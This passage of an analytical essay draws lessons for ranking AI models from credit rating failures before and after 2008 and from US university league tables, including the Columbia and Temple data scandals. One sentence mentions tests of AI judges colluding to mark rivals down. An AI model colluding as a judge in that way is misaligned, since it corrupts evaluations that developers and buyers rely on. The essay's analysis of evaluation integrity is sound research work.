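There is some evidence that competition has the effect the model predicts. Fitch was much smaller than Moody's and S&P in the mid-1990s and then grew quickly. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share in an industry, the other two agencies gave that industry's corporate bonds higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. However, Fitch did not gain market share at random across industries, so other differences between industries may explain part of the pattern.

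The evidence on shopping for ratings of complex securities is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had hidden the worse ratings. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had, which is the opposite of what one would expect from shopping alone. Both results may be correct, because the first study counted downgrades and the second counted defaults among AAA tranches.

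Griffin, Nickerson and Tang suggest that agencies also "catered" by loosening a rating to match a competitor's. The two agencies often made quite different assumptions about how likely a CDO's assets were to default together, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of identical size. Each tended to adjust its result upwards when the other's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for securities with two ratings, presumably because they took the second as independent confirmation, but a second rating adjusted to match the first would have confirmed very little.

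A buyer of AI models could make a similar mistake by requiring a high place in two rankings. This would make it harder to shop for favourable scores only if each ranking's organiser finalised its scores before seeing the other's.

### When the raters agree for the wrong reasons

Catering is one cause of herding, in which many opinions reflect the information of only a few. Another is agencies responding to one another's rating changes, which Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015) studied in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, using downgrades of mortgage securities after the crisis had begun. Fitch was on average the first to downgrade, but Moody's and S&P responded faster to each other than to Fitch, and they influenced Fitch more than Fitch influenced them. When two agencies' ratings differed, they were more likely to converge if Fitch was the one that had to downgrade.

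Some of this imitation may have been sensible learning, since a competitor's downgrade is evidence that a security is in trouble. But if the agencies had only been learning from each other, they would probably have paid close attention to whichever of them usually acted first. The pattern looks more like deference to the two largest agencies. These downgrades also came after the damage had started, so the pattern can't explain why the original ratings were too high.

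A shared assumption about house prices better explains those ratings. US house prices rose 89 per cent between 2000 and 2006, and the agencies' ratings left little room for a steep national fall. Witt (2010), a former manager at Moody's, called the agencies scapegoats. He accepted that the company had failed to see how large the bubble was, but said that almost every other major participant in the market had missed it too.

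Witt's point is a reasonable defence of the agencies' honesty, but it also means that their agreement was weak evidence that a rating was correct. By the formula for AI judges, three agencies whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent agencies. The 0.8 is illustrative, but any shared mistake about house prices would have raised the true correlation. A fourth agency with the same view of house prices would have added almost no information.

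Regulation also made investors act alike. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that some investors had to use ratings and that capital rules for others depended on them. From 2002, a US bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities made from mortgages. Thousands of institutions therefore had the same reason to buy AAA securities. When the agencies lowered the ratings, the rules pushed many institutions to sell or find more capital at the same time.

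A high rating also discouraged people from looking further. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that even a multibillion-dollar holding of top-rated mortgage debt would "not in any way have excited my attention".

Rules like these can even make investors want inflated ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Fazeli suggests that some investors wanted those returns without having to hold the extra capital that a lower rating would require. If that is right, changing who pays for ratings won't stop them from being inflated as long as a rule rewards investors for holding highly rated bonds. A government department that had to buy a highly ranked AI model might likewise favour whichever ranking let it buy the cheap model it already wanted.

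### The crisis in numbers

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans and $736 billion of CDOs, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Phil Angelides, who chaired the Commission, said at a hearing in June 2010 that Moody's had rated 42,625 mortgage securities AAA over those eight years, including 9,029 in 2006 alone, or more than 30 every working day (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). At the time of the hearing, only four American corporations had the same rating from Moody's. Moody's rated $869 billion worth of mortgage securities AAA in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. House prices had fallen only about 4 per cent from their peak when it began downgrading on a large scale in July 2007.

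Moody's had a strong incentive to keep rating complex securities, as its revenue from them grew by 523 per cent between 1998 and 2007. It also gave out 30 AAA grades a day, so it's hard to believe that its analysts examined each security closely.

The Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few resources and weak public oversight. It didn't estimate how much each contributed, and they are hard to separate now. A bank that could take its business elsewhere had more power over an agency that cared about market share, and an optimistic model made it easier for the agency to give the bank the rating it wanted.

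### The right order and the wrong level

A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, and many downgraded securities went on paying. Ospina and Uhlig followed losses on mortgage securities to the end of 2013, excluding CDOs, which they acknowledge did much worse. Securities first rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent of their principal on average, while those first rated below investment grade had lost more than half. AAA securities made mainly from subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) lost only 0.42 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the popular account of the crisis.

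The ratings therefore put these mortgage securities in roughly the right order. One notable exception was that about 28 per cent of AAA securities lost something, against 16 per cent of those rated AA, one grade lower. Most of the AAA losses were small, and when Ospina and Uhlig counted only losses above 10 per cent of principal, lower-rated securities rarely did better than higher-rated ones. Whether the order was right depended partly on whether an investor cared about any loss or only a large one, and a single grade couldn't reflect both.

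AAA ratings greatly understated the losses on mortgage securities. By Moody's table, $1 million of AAA securities should have lost about $55 over ten years. The actual average loss was about $23,000, roughly 400 times as much, and for securities issued between 2006 and 2008 it was close to $50,000. Ospina and Uhlig say that a loss of about 2 per cent, or $20,000 on $1 million, would be normal for a BBB security. The US capital rule required a bank to hold $16,000 against $1 million of AAA mortgage securities, which was less than the average loss, not counting the interest the bank earned.

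Part of that gap could be bad luck, because an expected loss is an average over many possible futures, and the one that occurred included an exceptional fall in house prices. But S&P said AAA securities could withstand a downturn like the Great Depression, so a severe downturn is a fair test of the rating.

The economist Michael Mandel makes the fullest case for the agencies in *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020). He took the ratings that Moody's and S&P had given by 2006 and counted defaults over the next ten years. Among both mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. He argues that it is reasonable to expect agencies to judge only relative risk within a sector, because nobody can predict how deep the next recession will be.

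That is a fair standard for an investor choosing between two mortgage securities. It is much less useful for a pension fund choosing between mortgage securities and government bonds, or for a regulator deciding how much capital a bank needs. Both need to know how risky a AAA mortgage security is, not just that it is safer than a BBB one. Mandel defends the grades as a ranking, but the law treated them as measures of absolute risk.

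Mandel also argues that the issuer-pays model gives the market a better signal than the alternatives. Because issuers pay, agencies can publish their ratings for everyone to criticise. He points out that investors also have conflicts of interest. Before they buy a bond, a cautious rating gets them a lower price, and once they own it, they want any downgrade to come late. He adds that if a public body assigned agencies to issuers at random, the agencies would have little reason to do better-than-average work. He cites research showing that investors partly correct for ratings shopping by demanding higher returns on bonds whose ratings are biased upwards.

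Fazeli's findings on Egan-Jones support the claim that investor-paid ratings can be inflated too, and free publication is an advantage. But Mandel's case against the alternatives rests mostly on what their incentives might lead agencies to do. Jiang and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found that S&P's ratings rose when issuers started paying, especially where the fees were likely to be high. Investors' corrections for bias also don't help when a rule requires a bank to count every AAA security as equally safe.

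Mandel proposes that outsiders judge agencies by whether they follow their published methods, since unpredictable events affect how the ratings turn out. The agency that Griffin and Tang studied failed that test. Of the CDOs it rated AAA before April 2007, 1.4 per cent met its stated limit on the chance of default for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA.

Griffin and Tang could establish this because the agency had written down a number for each grade. Organisers of value rankings rarely do, so outsiders usually couldn't check their work in the same way.

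## The repair of credit rating after 2008

In July 2010, Congress responded to the failed mortgage ratings by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. The act required regulators to stop relying on ratings, exposed the rating agencies to more lawsuits and made them publish more about their work. Congress also asked the SEC to consider letting a board choose the agency that rates each deal. Issuers continued to pay for ratings after the act passed.

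### Taking ratings out of the rules

A rule that rewards investors for holding AAA securities creates demand for AAA ratings, accurate or not. Congress wrote section 939A to end this. According to CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*, a summary from the University of New South Wales, every federal agency had to replace the references to ratings in its own rules with a standard of creditworthiness that it considered suitable. The work was slow, and regulators were still doing it in 2013.

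The Dodd-Frank reforms seem to have had some effect. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a company's bond was investment grade, a third rating, typically from Fitch, could settle the question for investors bound by rules that relied on ratings. *The Game Changer*, a study of companies with several ratings, found that fewer companies near the investment-grade line asked for a third rating after Dodd-Frank. The third rating also had a much weaker effect on borrowing costs for companies that Moody's and S&P had split on. Part of its earlier value apparently came from the rules, not from the information it gave investors.

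Bradshaw concludes that regulators still rely heavily on ratings. Section 939A applies only to federal agencies, not to the states, which regulate insurers. A regulator that drops ratings must also find another way to judge borrowers. A public body that removed a value ranking from its purchasing rules would have the same problem.

### A board to choose the rater

Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker wanted to stop banks from choosing which agency rated the securities they sold. Under their amendment, a board would assign an agency to give each structured product, such as a mortgage security or a CDO, its first rating. In a Senate speech in July 2013, Franken said the board would consist mainly of investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments, but would also include rating agencies, banks and academics. The board would assign work based on each agency's capacity and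 expertise, and later also on its record of accuracy.

Having the board assign the agency would have dealt directly with rating shopping. In the earlier example of three agencies, a bad bond's chance of passing falls from 49 to 20 per cent when someone other than the bank picks the agency. The board would have assigned only the first rating, so a bank could presumably have bought others, but investors would have had one that the bank hadn't chosen. Assignment would not have corrected a mistake that all the agencies shared, such as their view of house prices.

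The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35, HousingWire reported. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, says Congress took it out of the bill after an outcry from the rating industry. A weaker version survived as section 939F. It required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless the agency decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better, according to the law firm Chapman.

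The SEC sent its study to Congress in December 2012. According to another law firm, Orrick, the SEC compared the board with two alternatives, a stronger data-sharing rule and new ways of paying the agencies, and recommended a public discussion. It held the discussion in May 2013. Two months later the senators were still urging the SEC to write a rule, but it never adopted the board.

The law made delay easy because it set no deadline for the SEC to choose. The industry also opposed the plan. The agencies said they could easily manage any conflict of interest, Carrier Management (2013) reported, and an S&P representative warned at the SEC's meeting that government assignment could slow markets.

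The board would also have faced practical difficulties. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* includes questions about the board's own conflicts of interest and about whether scoring the agencies would interfere with their methods. Scoring would also have taken years. Suppose one agency's AAA tranches default 1 per cent of the time and another's 2 per cent. If the tranches defaulted independently, the board would need roughly 1,200 from each agency to be reasonably sure which was better. It would need more in a crisis, when defaults aren't independent.

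Dyess expects the board to bring new conflicts and more bureaucracy but still prefers it to the existing system. Mandel objects that agencies would have little reason to do good work if a public body assigned them at random. That objection applies less to this design, because accurate agencies would eventually get more business. No regulator has tried the board, so both sides rely on predictions.

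### Shared data for unpaid raters

Under Rule 17g-5, a bank can still choose which agency it hires to rate an asset-backed security, but it must post the information it gives that agency on a website that other recognised agencies can open. The SEC explains that these agencies must certify that they will use the information only to determine or monitor credit ratings. An agency that nobody had hired could then publish its own rating, which would make a lenient paid rating easier to notice.

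Hardly any agency issued unpaid ratings under the programme. Franken told the Senat that it had produced "only one or two ratings" by the time of the SEC's study. He was promoting a rival plan, but the reasons others gave at the SEC's meeting make the figure believable. Joseph Petro of Morningstar's rating business said that unpaid ratings were not the best use of a growing agency's resources. Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, noted that harsh unpaid ratings may be a poor way to win business from issuers.

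Some agencies did publish comments on their rivals' ratings, and SEC staff welcomed this as a gain in transparency, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*. A comment costs much less than a full rating. Likewise, if the organiser of a value ranking published every answer and verdict, nobody might check them unless paid to.

### Methods and track records

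Regulators did carry out the disclosure reforms. Before Dodd-Frank, the SEC had already examined the three largest agencies and adopted rules requiring them to disclose more about their methods and past performance. Dodd-Frank also required agencies to report yearly on their internal controls, and it required outside checks on the assets behind a security to be published. The SEC opened an Office of Credit Ratings in 2012 to monitor compliance, and a large set of final rules began to take effect in November 2014.

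Bradshaw, then a law student, reviewed the office's reports in 2020 and judged that it neither deterred misconduct nor enforced the rules. That may be too harsh, since nobody can observe how the agencies would have behaved without the office. The effect of disclosure is also hard to measure, because other changes came at the same time. But disclosure does let outsiders compare an agency's ratings with its stated method, as Griffin and Tang did with private data.

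A track record is easier to interpret when a grade means the same thing everywhere. Congress asked the SEC to study whether to standardise rating terms, including across types of asset, so that AAA would mean the same for a mortgage security as for a company's bond. FindKnowDo's *SEC Staff Recommends SEC Take No Action in Report on Credit Rating* reports that in 2012 SEC staff recommended taking no action on standardisation and concentrating on the disclosure rules instead. Regulators therefore never tried the reform that most directly addressed mortgage ratings being set at the wrong level. The publisher of a value ranking could follow the disclosure rules only in part, because it can disclose its methods but has no defaults to put in a track record.

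### The agencies refuse to be quoted

When a company sells securities to the public, US law makes experts such as accountants liable for false statements they let the company quote in its official documents. An SEC rule had exempted the large rating agencies from this liability. Dodd-Frank removed the exemption in July 2010, and the agencies immediately refused to let companies quote their ratings.

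The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the change for structured products (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*). The ratings of these products had failed worst. The change remained in force for corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided the liability there by continuing to withhold their consent.

The agencies could make the SEC retreat because the market couldn't operate without their ratings. If a government refused to buy any AI model without a value rank, the ranking's publisher would gain similar power. It could threaten to stop publishing rather than accept responsibility for mistakes.

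A second change to liability took effect and remained in force. The agencies had long argued that ratings were opinions protected by the Constitution as free speech, so an investor who sued had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under Dodd-Frank, an investor could proceed with a suit by showing that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security.

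### Lower ratings that told investors less

Heavier penalties might make an agency more careful, but an agency can also protect itself from them by lowering its ratings generally. Investors may sue an agency that gave a high rating to a borrower who defaults, but they have little reason to sue over a rating that was too low.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested which effect was stronger, using corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. The odds that a comparable bond was rated below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it. If 30 per cent of such bonds had been rated that low before the Act, about 34 per cent would be afterwards.

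Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the Act, a downgraded company's bonds fell by 1.02 per cent on average and its shares by 2.46 per cent. After the Act, they fell by 0.65 and 1.25 per cent, while the response of bond prices to upgrades stayed the same. The simplest explanation is that investors trusted downgrades less, because the agency might only be protecting itself. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had little business and Moody's and S&P had more to lose from a damaged reputation.

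Dimitrov and colleagues also report that the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times as high. This figure is less persuasive because it counts as a false warning any bond rated below investment grade that didn't default within a year, and most such bonds survive a year even when the rating is right. More low ratings would therefore produce more false warnings almost automatically.

The study covers less than two years after the Act, and that period followed a deep recession, which might have made the agencies cautious. But the results held when the researchers adjusted for economic conditions, and ratings had not changed in the same way around the 2001 recession in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to structured products. The study is good evidence that one-sided penalties can damage ratings that were working fairly well,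 but it can't show whether penalties would have improved the mortgage ratings.

Later research supports the general picture but suggests a second cause. Dodd-Frank also ended an exemption that had made it easier for companies to share confidential information with rating agencies. *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises a study which found that companies then shared less bad news with the agencies and that downgrades came later. Investors learn less from a late downgrade, so prices might have reacted less even if the agencies had not been protecting themselves.

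Rated companies also changed their behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. Low-rated companies had the most to fear from another downgrade, deserved or not.

### Two ratings and rotation in Europe

A 2009 European Union regulation required rating agencies to register, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, has supervised them directly since 2011. A 2013 amendment added two rules that the United States doesn't have. An issuer that wants a rating for a structured product must hire at least two agencies. An agency may generally rate new products built from slices of other securities, as many CDOs were, for no more than four years if the underlying assets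 come from the same lender.

The EU rule requiring a second rating keeps out more bad bonds only to the extent that the two agencies work separately and make different mistakes. Before 2008, agencies often adjusted their CDO ratings to match each other's.

Rotation weakens an agency's hope of keeping a client for decades, and a new agency may notice what the old one missed. But agencies also have to learn unfamiliar deals every few years. The rule has applied to few deals, because these products became rare after the crisis and the EU banned most new ones from 2019. It therefore offers little evidence about whether rotation would help with AI audits.

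### Private ratings for insurers

The largest recent dispute is over private credit, mainly loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. Many of these loans carry private ratings. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025) quotes the SEC's definition of a private rating as one that an agency gives to the issuer or a few others but does not publish.

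US insurers are major users of credit ratings. They hold $1.2 trillion in private credit, according to Rodriguez (2026), *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*. The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate their rules. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now privately placed, meaning that issuers sold them directly to selected investors (Rosanes, 2026, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*).

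State rules give insurers a strong reason to want high ratings. The NAIC sorts investments into six classes, and an insurer needs less capital for those in the better classes. An unrated loan goes into the worst class. The insurer can pay the NAIC's valuation office to grade the loan or use a rating from a private agency.

In private credit, the insurer that holds a loan may also be the customer who orders its rating. An insurer that can hold less capital when the rating is high has some of the same incentives as an issuer, although critics of issuer-pays ratings before 2008 often argued that investors would pay for accuracy. Fazeli suspected that investors who paid Egan-Jones for its ratings of public bonds had similar incentives.

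The NAIC tried to measure the inflation, and the Financial Times reported the details in articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, sent to ESMA. Scope competes with the agencies the articles criticise, so its choice of articles isn't neutral, but the figures are the NAIC's. US insurers held 2,850 privately rated securities in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023. Small agencies had rated 86 per cent of those held in 2023.

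Grades based on private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than those from the NAIC's office. A notch is the smallest step on the scale, and three notches separate a BB loan, which is below investment grade, from a BBB one. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In 2023, 109 securities switched from a grade by the office to one based on a private rating. Of these, 80 per cent received a higher grade and 4 per cent a lower one.

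The last comparison doesn't show that the typical private rating is too high. An insurer that receives a disappointing private rating has little reason to switch, so most switches would be upgrades even if the agencies were right on average, which would still be rating shopping. The 2.74-notch gap is better evidence of inflation, although this relies on the NAIC's office judging risk correctly.

The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 to clarify its analysis, but Fitch relied on it later that month to criticise smaller agencies. One of them, Kroll (now KBRA), called the research "statistically unsound". The figures are therefore a reason to investigate, but they do not establish how far private ratings are inflated.

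Newer research also found a systematic bias in these ratings, according to the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. That is roughly 180 per analyst, or three every four working days, which leaves little time to examine a complicated loan.

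KBRA says it uses the same standards for private and public ratings, and has published research showing that the two are about equally stable. But a rating can be stable and wrong, as AAA mortgage ratings were until 2007, so comparing defaults would be better evidence for its claim.

US regulators have begun to act. In August 2026 the SEC declined to let Egan-Jones register as a rater of asset-backed and government securities (Egan-Jones, 2026). The company said it expected to address any concerns. It kept its existing registrations and its recognition by the NAIC, so insurers can still use its other ratings. In September the NAIC set out new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. It was also defending its supervision against criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

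European rules, as written, are stricter. A private rating may go to at most 150 people, and nobody may use it to meet a regulatory requirement. Ratings for regulatory use should be public or open to any subscriber. But agencies now sell "restricted subscription" ratings, which count for regulatory purposes even though only selected subscribers with an economic interest can see them.

ESMA's *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings* (April 2026) includes questions about cherry-picking and about how often issuers seek restricted ratings from several agencies. Outsiders can't easily tell whether or how often these things happen without a public record of who asked for which ratings. It would also be hard for them to tell if a developer had privately commissioned several value rankings and shown a buyer only the best one.

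### Which reforms regulators tried

| Reform | What regulators did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings out of federal rules | Carried out slowly | Some demand for extra ratings fell, but state insurance rules still use ratings |
| Board to assign agencies | Studied, never adopted | Untested |
| Data for unpaid raters | Carried out | One or two ratings by late 2012 |
| Disclosure of methods and records | Carried out | Outsiders can check more, but enforcement may be weak |
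| Same meaning for a grade everywhere | SEC staff advised against it | Untested |
| Liability for quoted ratings | Suspended for structured products | Agencies refused to be quoted |
| Easier lawsuits | Carried out | Corporate ratings fell and downgrades told investors less |
| Two ratings for structured products (EU) | Carried out | Depends on agencies working separately |
| Rotation of agencies (EU) | Carried out for a narrow group | Few deals to apply to |

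The data-sharing rule and the liability for quoted ratings failed most clearly, because both required the agencies to act against their business interests. The two untested US reforms would have changed who chooses the rater and what a grade has to mean. The most important faults of the mortgage ratings were probably in those two areas, and an organiser of value rankings could still avoid both faults from the start.

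## University league tables: peer votes, false data and paid advice

Some university rankings, unlike credit ratings, depend partly on the opinions of people at the institutions they rank. U.S. News & World Report, which publishes the best-known American league table, asks university presidents, provosts and admissions deans to score one another's institutions. This survey is the closest equivalent, among older kinds of ranking, to a peer-derived score for AI models.

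### University leaders as judges

The first U.S. News ranking, in 1983, consisted entirely of these opinions. The publisher began adding statistics in 1988, and by 2006 the survey made up 25 per cent of the overall score, according to Bastedo and Bowman (2009) in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*. By the 2022 edition, its share was 20 per cent.

University leaders score each institution from 1 ("marginal") to 5 ("distinguished"), and U.S. News averages the scores. It weights every response equally, whereas EigenBench gives more weight to scores from higher-scoring models. Leaders can score their own institutions, just as EigenBench's models can score themselves.

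Kelchen (2023) reports in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* that the response rate among leaders fell from 68 per cent in 1989 to 48 per cent in 2009 and 30.8 per cent in 2023. Those who still respond may be the ones who care most about the result.

Voters also can't know most of the institutions on the form. In 2009 the president of Clemson University in South Carolina was asked to score about 260 universities and answered "don't know" for only 21. Voters can easily fill gaps in their knowledge with the previous year's ranking.

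Oberlin College may have suffered from this. It ranked fifth among liberal arts colleges in 1983 and again in 1987, when the rankings used only reputation. Once U.S. News added statistics, Oberlin fell out of the top ten, and by the mid-1990s it had nearly left the top 25. Its peer score then drifted down towards its overall rank, although the college had changed little.

### Ranks that shape later votes

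Bastedo and Bowman tested whether published ranks influence later peer scores, using 1989 and 2006 data on the top 25 liberal arts colleges and top 25 national universities of 1989. An institution's overall rank in 1989 predicted its peer score in 2006, even after they accounted for its 1989 peer score and later changes in its statistics. Among the liberal arts colleges, a 1989 rank one standard deviation better predicted a 2006 peer score about half a standard deviation better. Among the national universities, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Peer scores in 1989 did not significantly predict overall ranks in 2006.

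Bastedo and Bowman conclude that ranks drive reputation, and they reject the idea that leaders were just slow to notice changes in quality. Their controls don't fully rule that out, because they cover only changes after 1989. Leaders could still have been slow to notice strengths that a college already had in 1989 and that the statistics reflected first.

Bowman and Bastedo's *Anchoring effects in world university rankings* offers a cleaner test because it follows a new ranking, the Times world university ranking, through its first three years from 2004. The first ranking influenced later peer scores, but the second had no detectable effect on the scores in the third year. This pattern looks more like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, than gradual learning about which universities were good. Learning would probably have kept changing leaders' opinions. The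 U.S. News effect also faded, since ranks in 2000 did not predict peer scores in 2006.

Robert Morse, who ran the U.S. News rankings data, defended the survey to Inside Higher Ed, saying that the scores were stable because universities change slowly, and that the institutions with the best reputations also had the best figures for graduation, retention and admissions. Both points are probably true, but leaders who copied the ranking would also produce stable scores that matched those figures, because the ranking is built mostly from them.

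Ranks influence the peer votes that help determine them, so an error can persist after someone has corrected its source. Suppose that a university's overall score is 80 per cent statistics and 20 per cent peer opinion, and that its peer score moves 30 per cent of the way towards its overall score each year. The university deserves 70 points on both parts but reports false statistics worth 80. Its overall score immediately rises to 78. After four years of false reports, its peer score has risen from 70 to almost 77. When someone corrects the statistics, the overall score falls to 71.3, still above the 70 it deserves.

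The accurate statistics then slowly pull the peer score back down. A ranking made only of peer opinion, like the U.S. News one before 1988, has no other data to correct it. EigenBench also uses only peer judgements, but its judges compare new answers without knowing who wrote them, which blocks the most direct form of the feedback loop. A less direct form could still develop if developers copied the top-ranked model's style and judges came to take that style as a sign of kindness. A human panel would also be open to anchoring unless the organiser hid the models' names and collected the verdicts before publishing any scores.

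### Marking rivals down

In June 2009 Catherine Watt, who had been Clemson's institutional researcher, told a conference in Atlanta how the university had climbed from 38th to 22nd among public research universities since 2001. Inside Higher Ed reported that people gasped when she said Clemson's officials rated "all programs other than Clemson below average" in the reputation survey. She said she was confident her president was not the only one doing this.

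Clemson called the accusations "outrageous" and compared them to urban legends in a statement quoted by the economics blog Market Design (2009). Watt said that reports of her talk had missed its point, according to *Clemson official* (Pope, 2009). The university then released some of its leaders' survey forms, with the names of the other institutions removed.

The forms partly supported each side. The provost had scored 29 universities at least as highly as Clemson. The president, James Barker, had given Clemson a 4 and no other university more than a 3, which put Clemson above Harvard, Stanford and Yale. He gave 18 universities a 3, 94 a 2 and 126 a 1, an average of about 1.5. Barker told Inside Higher Ed that he was a hard grader who sincerely thought Clemson gave undergraduates the best experience. He also said that one form among hundreds couldn't move a university up or down, and U.S.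 News discards the highest and lowest scores for each institution.

Barker was right about a single form. If 200 leaders score a university and one of them gives it a 1 instead of a 3, its average falls by 0.01. But if 20 do the same, the average falls by about 0.2, and discarding the extremes makes little difference. That is a large shift for this survey; UCLA's peer score, for example, moved by only 0.1 in the 2026 edition.

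Leaders who mark down all other universities equally hardly affect the order of those universities. Those who mark down only their closest rivals do more harm, and their forms look more reasonable. A small panel is also easier to influence. On the same scale, one insincere judge among ten would lower a rival's average by as much as 20 insincere leaders among 200. That judge could do so without the collusion that Chang and colleagues tested among AI judges.

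### Columbia's class sizes

The other 80 per cent of the U.S. News score came from statistics, many of which the universities supplied themselves. In the 2022 edition, Columbia University tied for second place with Harvard and MIT, up from 18th in 1988. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wondered why it had risen so far and compared its figures with public records. He published the results in February 2022 in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*.

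To check the class sizes, he compiled a list of nearly every relevant course from Columbia's online directory, which gives each course's enrolment. He couldn't tell which graduate courses had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the figure twice, once with all the uncertain courses and once with none. Columbia's claim was far outside the resulting range.

| Figure | Reported to U.S. News | Thaddeus's check | Columbia's figure in September 2022 |
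|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty who work full time | 96.5% | 74.1% | No error admitted |

The easiest discrepancy to find was in Columbia's count of part-time teachers outside medicine, which it reported as 173 to U.S. News and 1,662 to the federal government. Columbia also claimed to have six students for every teacher, while Thaddeus put the true number between eight and 11.

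Columbia officials first said that they had rounded up to the 100 per cent figure and believed they had some leeway. *The 100 percent figure was rounded up* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, expressed surprise that the information had been public all along and that nobody had noticed sooner. In September the university admitted in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had misreported class sizes and faculty degrees.

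It is unclear when the errors began. Columbia had reported the same six-to-one ratio every year since 2008, and a later lawsuit covered students who attended from 2016 to 2022. Most leading universities publish a standard set of statistics called the Common Data Set, which makes such errors easier to spot. Columbia had prepared one for internal use but did not release it until after the scandal.

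U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th. The drop doesn't measure how much the false figures had helped, because Columbia had submitted no data that year. Thaddeus thought the new rank was no better a guide than the old one. In Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions* (2022), he called it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

### Temple's online MBA

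Columbia said it had used faulty methods, but at Temple University in Philadelphia, Moshe Porat, the dean of the Fox business school, committed fraud. Fox told U.S. News that all 255 students in its online MBA had taken the GMAT, a standard admissions test, when only 42 had. Partly because of such figures, the programme ranked first in the country from 2015 to 2018. Fox's part-time MBA rose from 53rd to seventh.

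A staff member, William Rieth, noticed the test figure in September 2017 and twice told the colleague who prepared the submission. He testified that she didn't correct it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Keep a lid on it,’ ousted Temple dean Moishe Porat said* (2021). In January 2018 the journalist John Byrne asked in print how a school that often waived the test could have a 100 per cent rate. Other administrators then insisted on telling U.S. News, which removed the programme from the ranking. The false reporting had gone on since at least 2014, and possibly since 2010.

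Enrolment in the online MBA grew from 133 to 336 in three years, and prosecutors estimated that the high rank brought the two programmes almost $40 million in tuition. When U.S. News ranked them again, it placed both 41st, and within two years online enrolment had fallen to 106.

A jury convicted Porat of fraud in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. He argued on appeal that students had received the education they paid for. The appeals court disagreed because a jury could reasonably find that the students had also paid for the value of a highly ranked degree (Chung, 2023, *United States of America v. Moshe Porat*). The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2025 (Ethier, 2025, *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Former Temple Business Dean’s Appeal*).

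At both universities, someone with no role in compiling the ranking found the error by comparing one figure with something else they knew. The AI Safety Index also relies on companies' own reports, so publishing every figure it uses would help outsiders catch errors in the same way.

### Schools that reorganise around the score

Most universities change what they do rather than falsify data, and some of the changes are real improvements. At Clemson, the share of first-year students who stayed for a second year rose from 82 to 89 per cent, and the graduation rate from 72 to 78 per cent. U.S. News also rewards classes of under 20 students, and Clemson trimmed classes of 20 to 25 to 18 or 19 while letting a class of 55 grow to 70.

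That can make teaching worse while it raises the score. Suppose that 143 students fill four classes of 22 and one of 55. The university cuts the four classes to 18 each and moves the other 16 students into the large one, which grows to 71. The share of classes with fewer than 20 students rises from zero to 80 per cent, and the share with 50 or more stays the same. But the average student's class grows from about 35 students to about 44.

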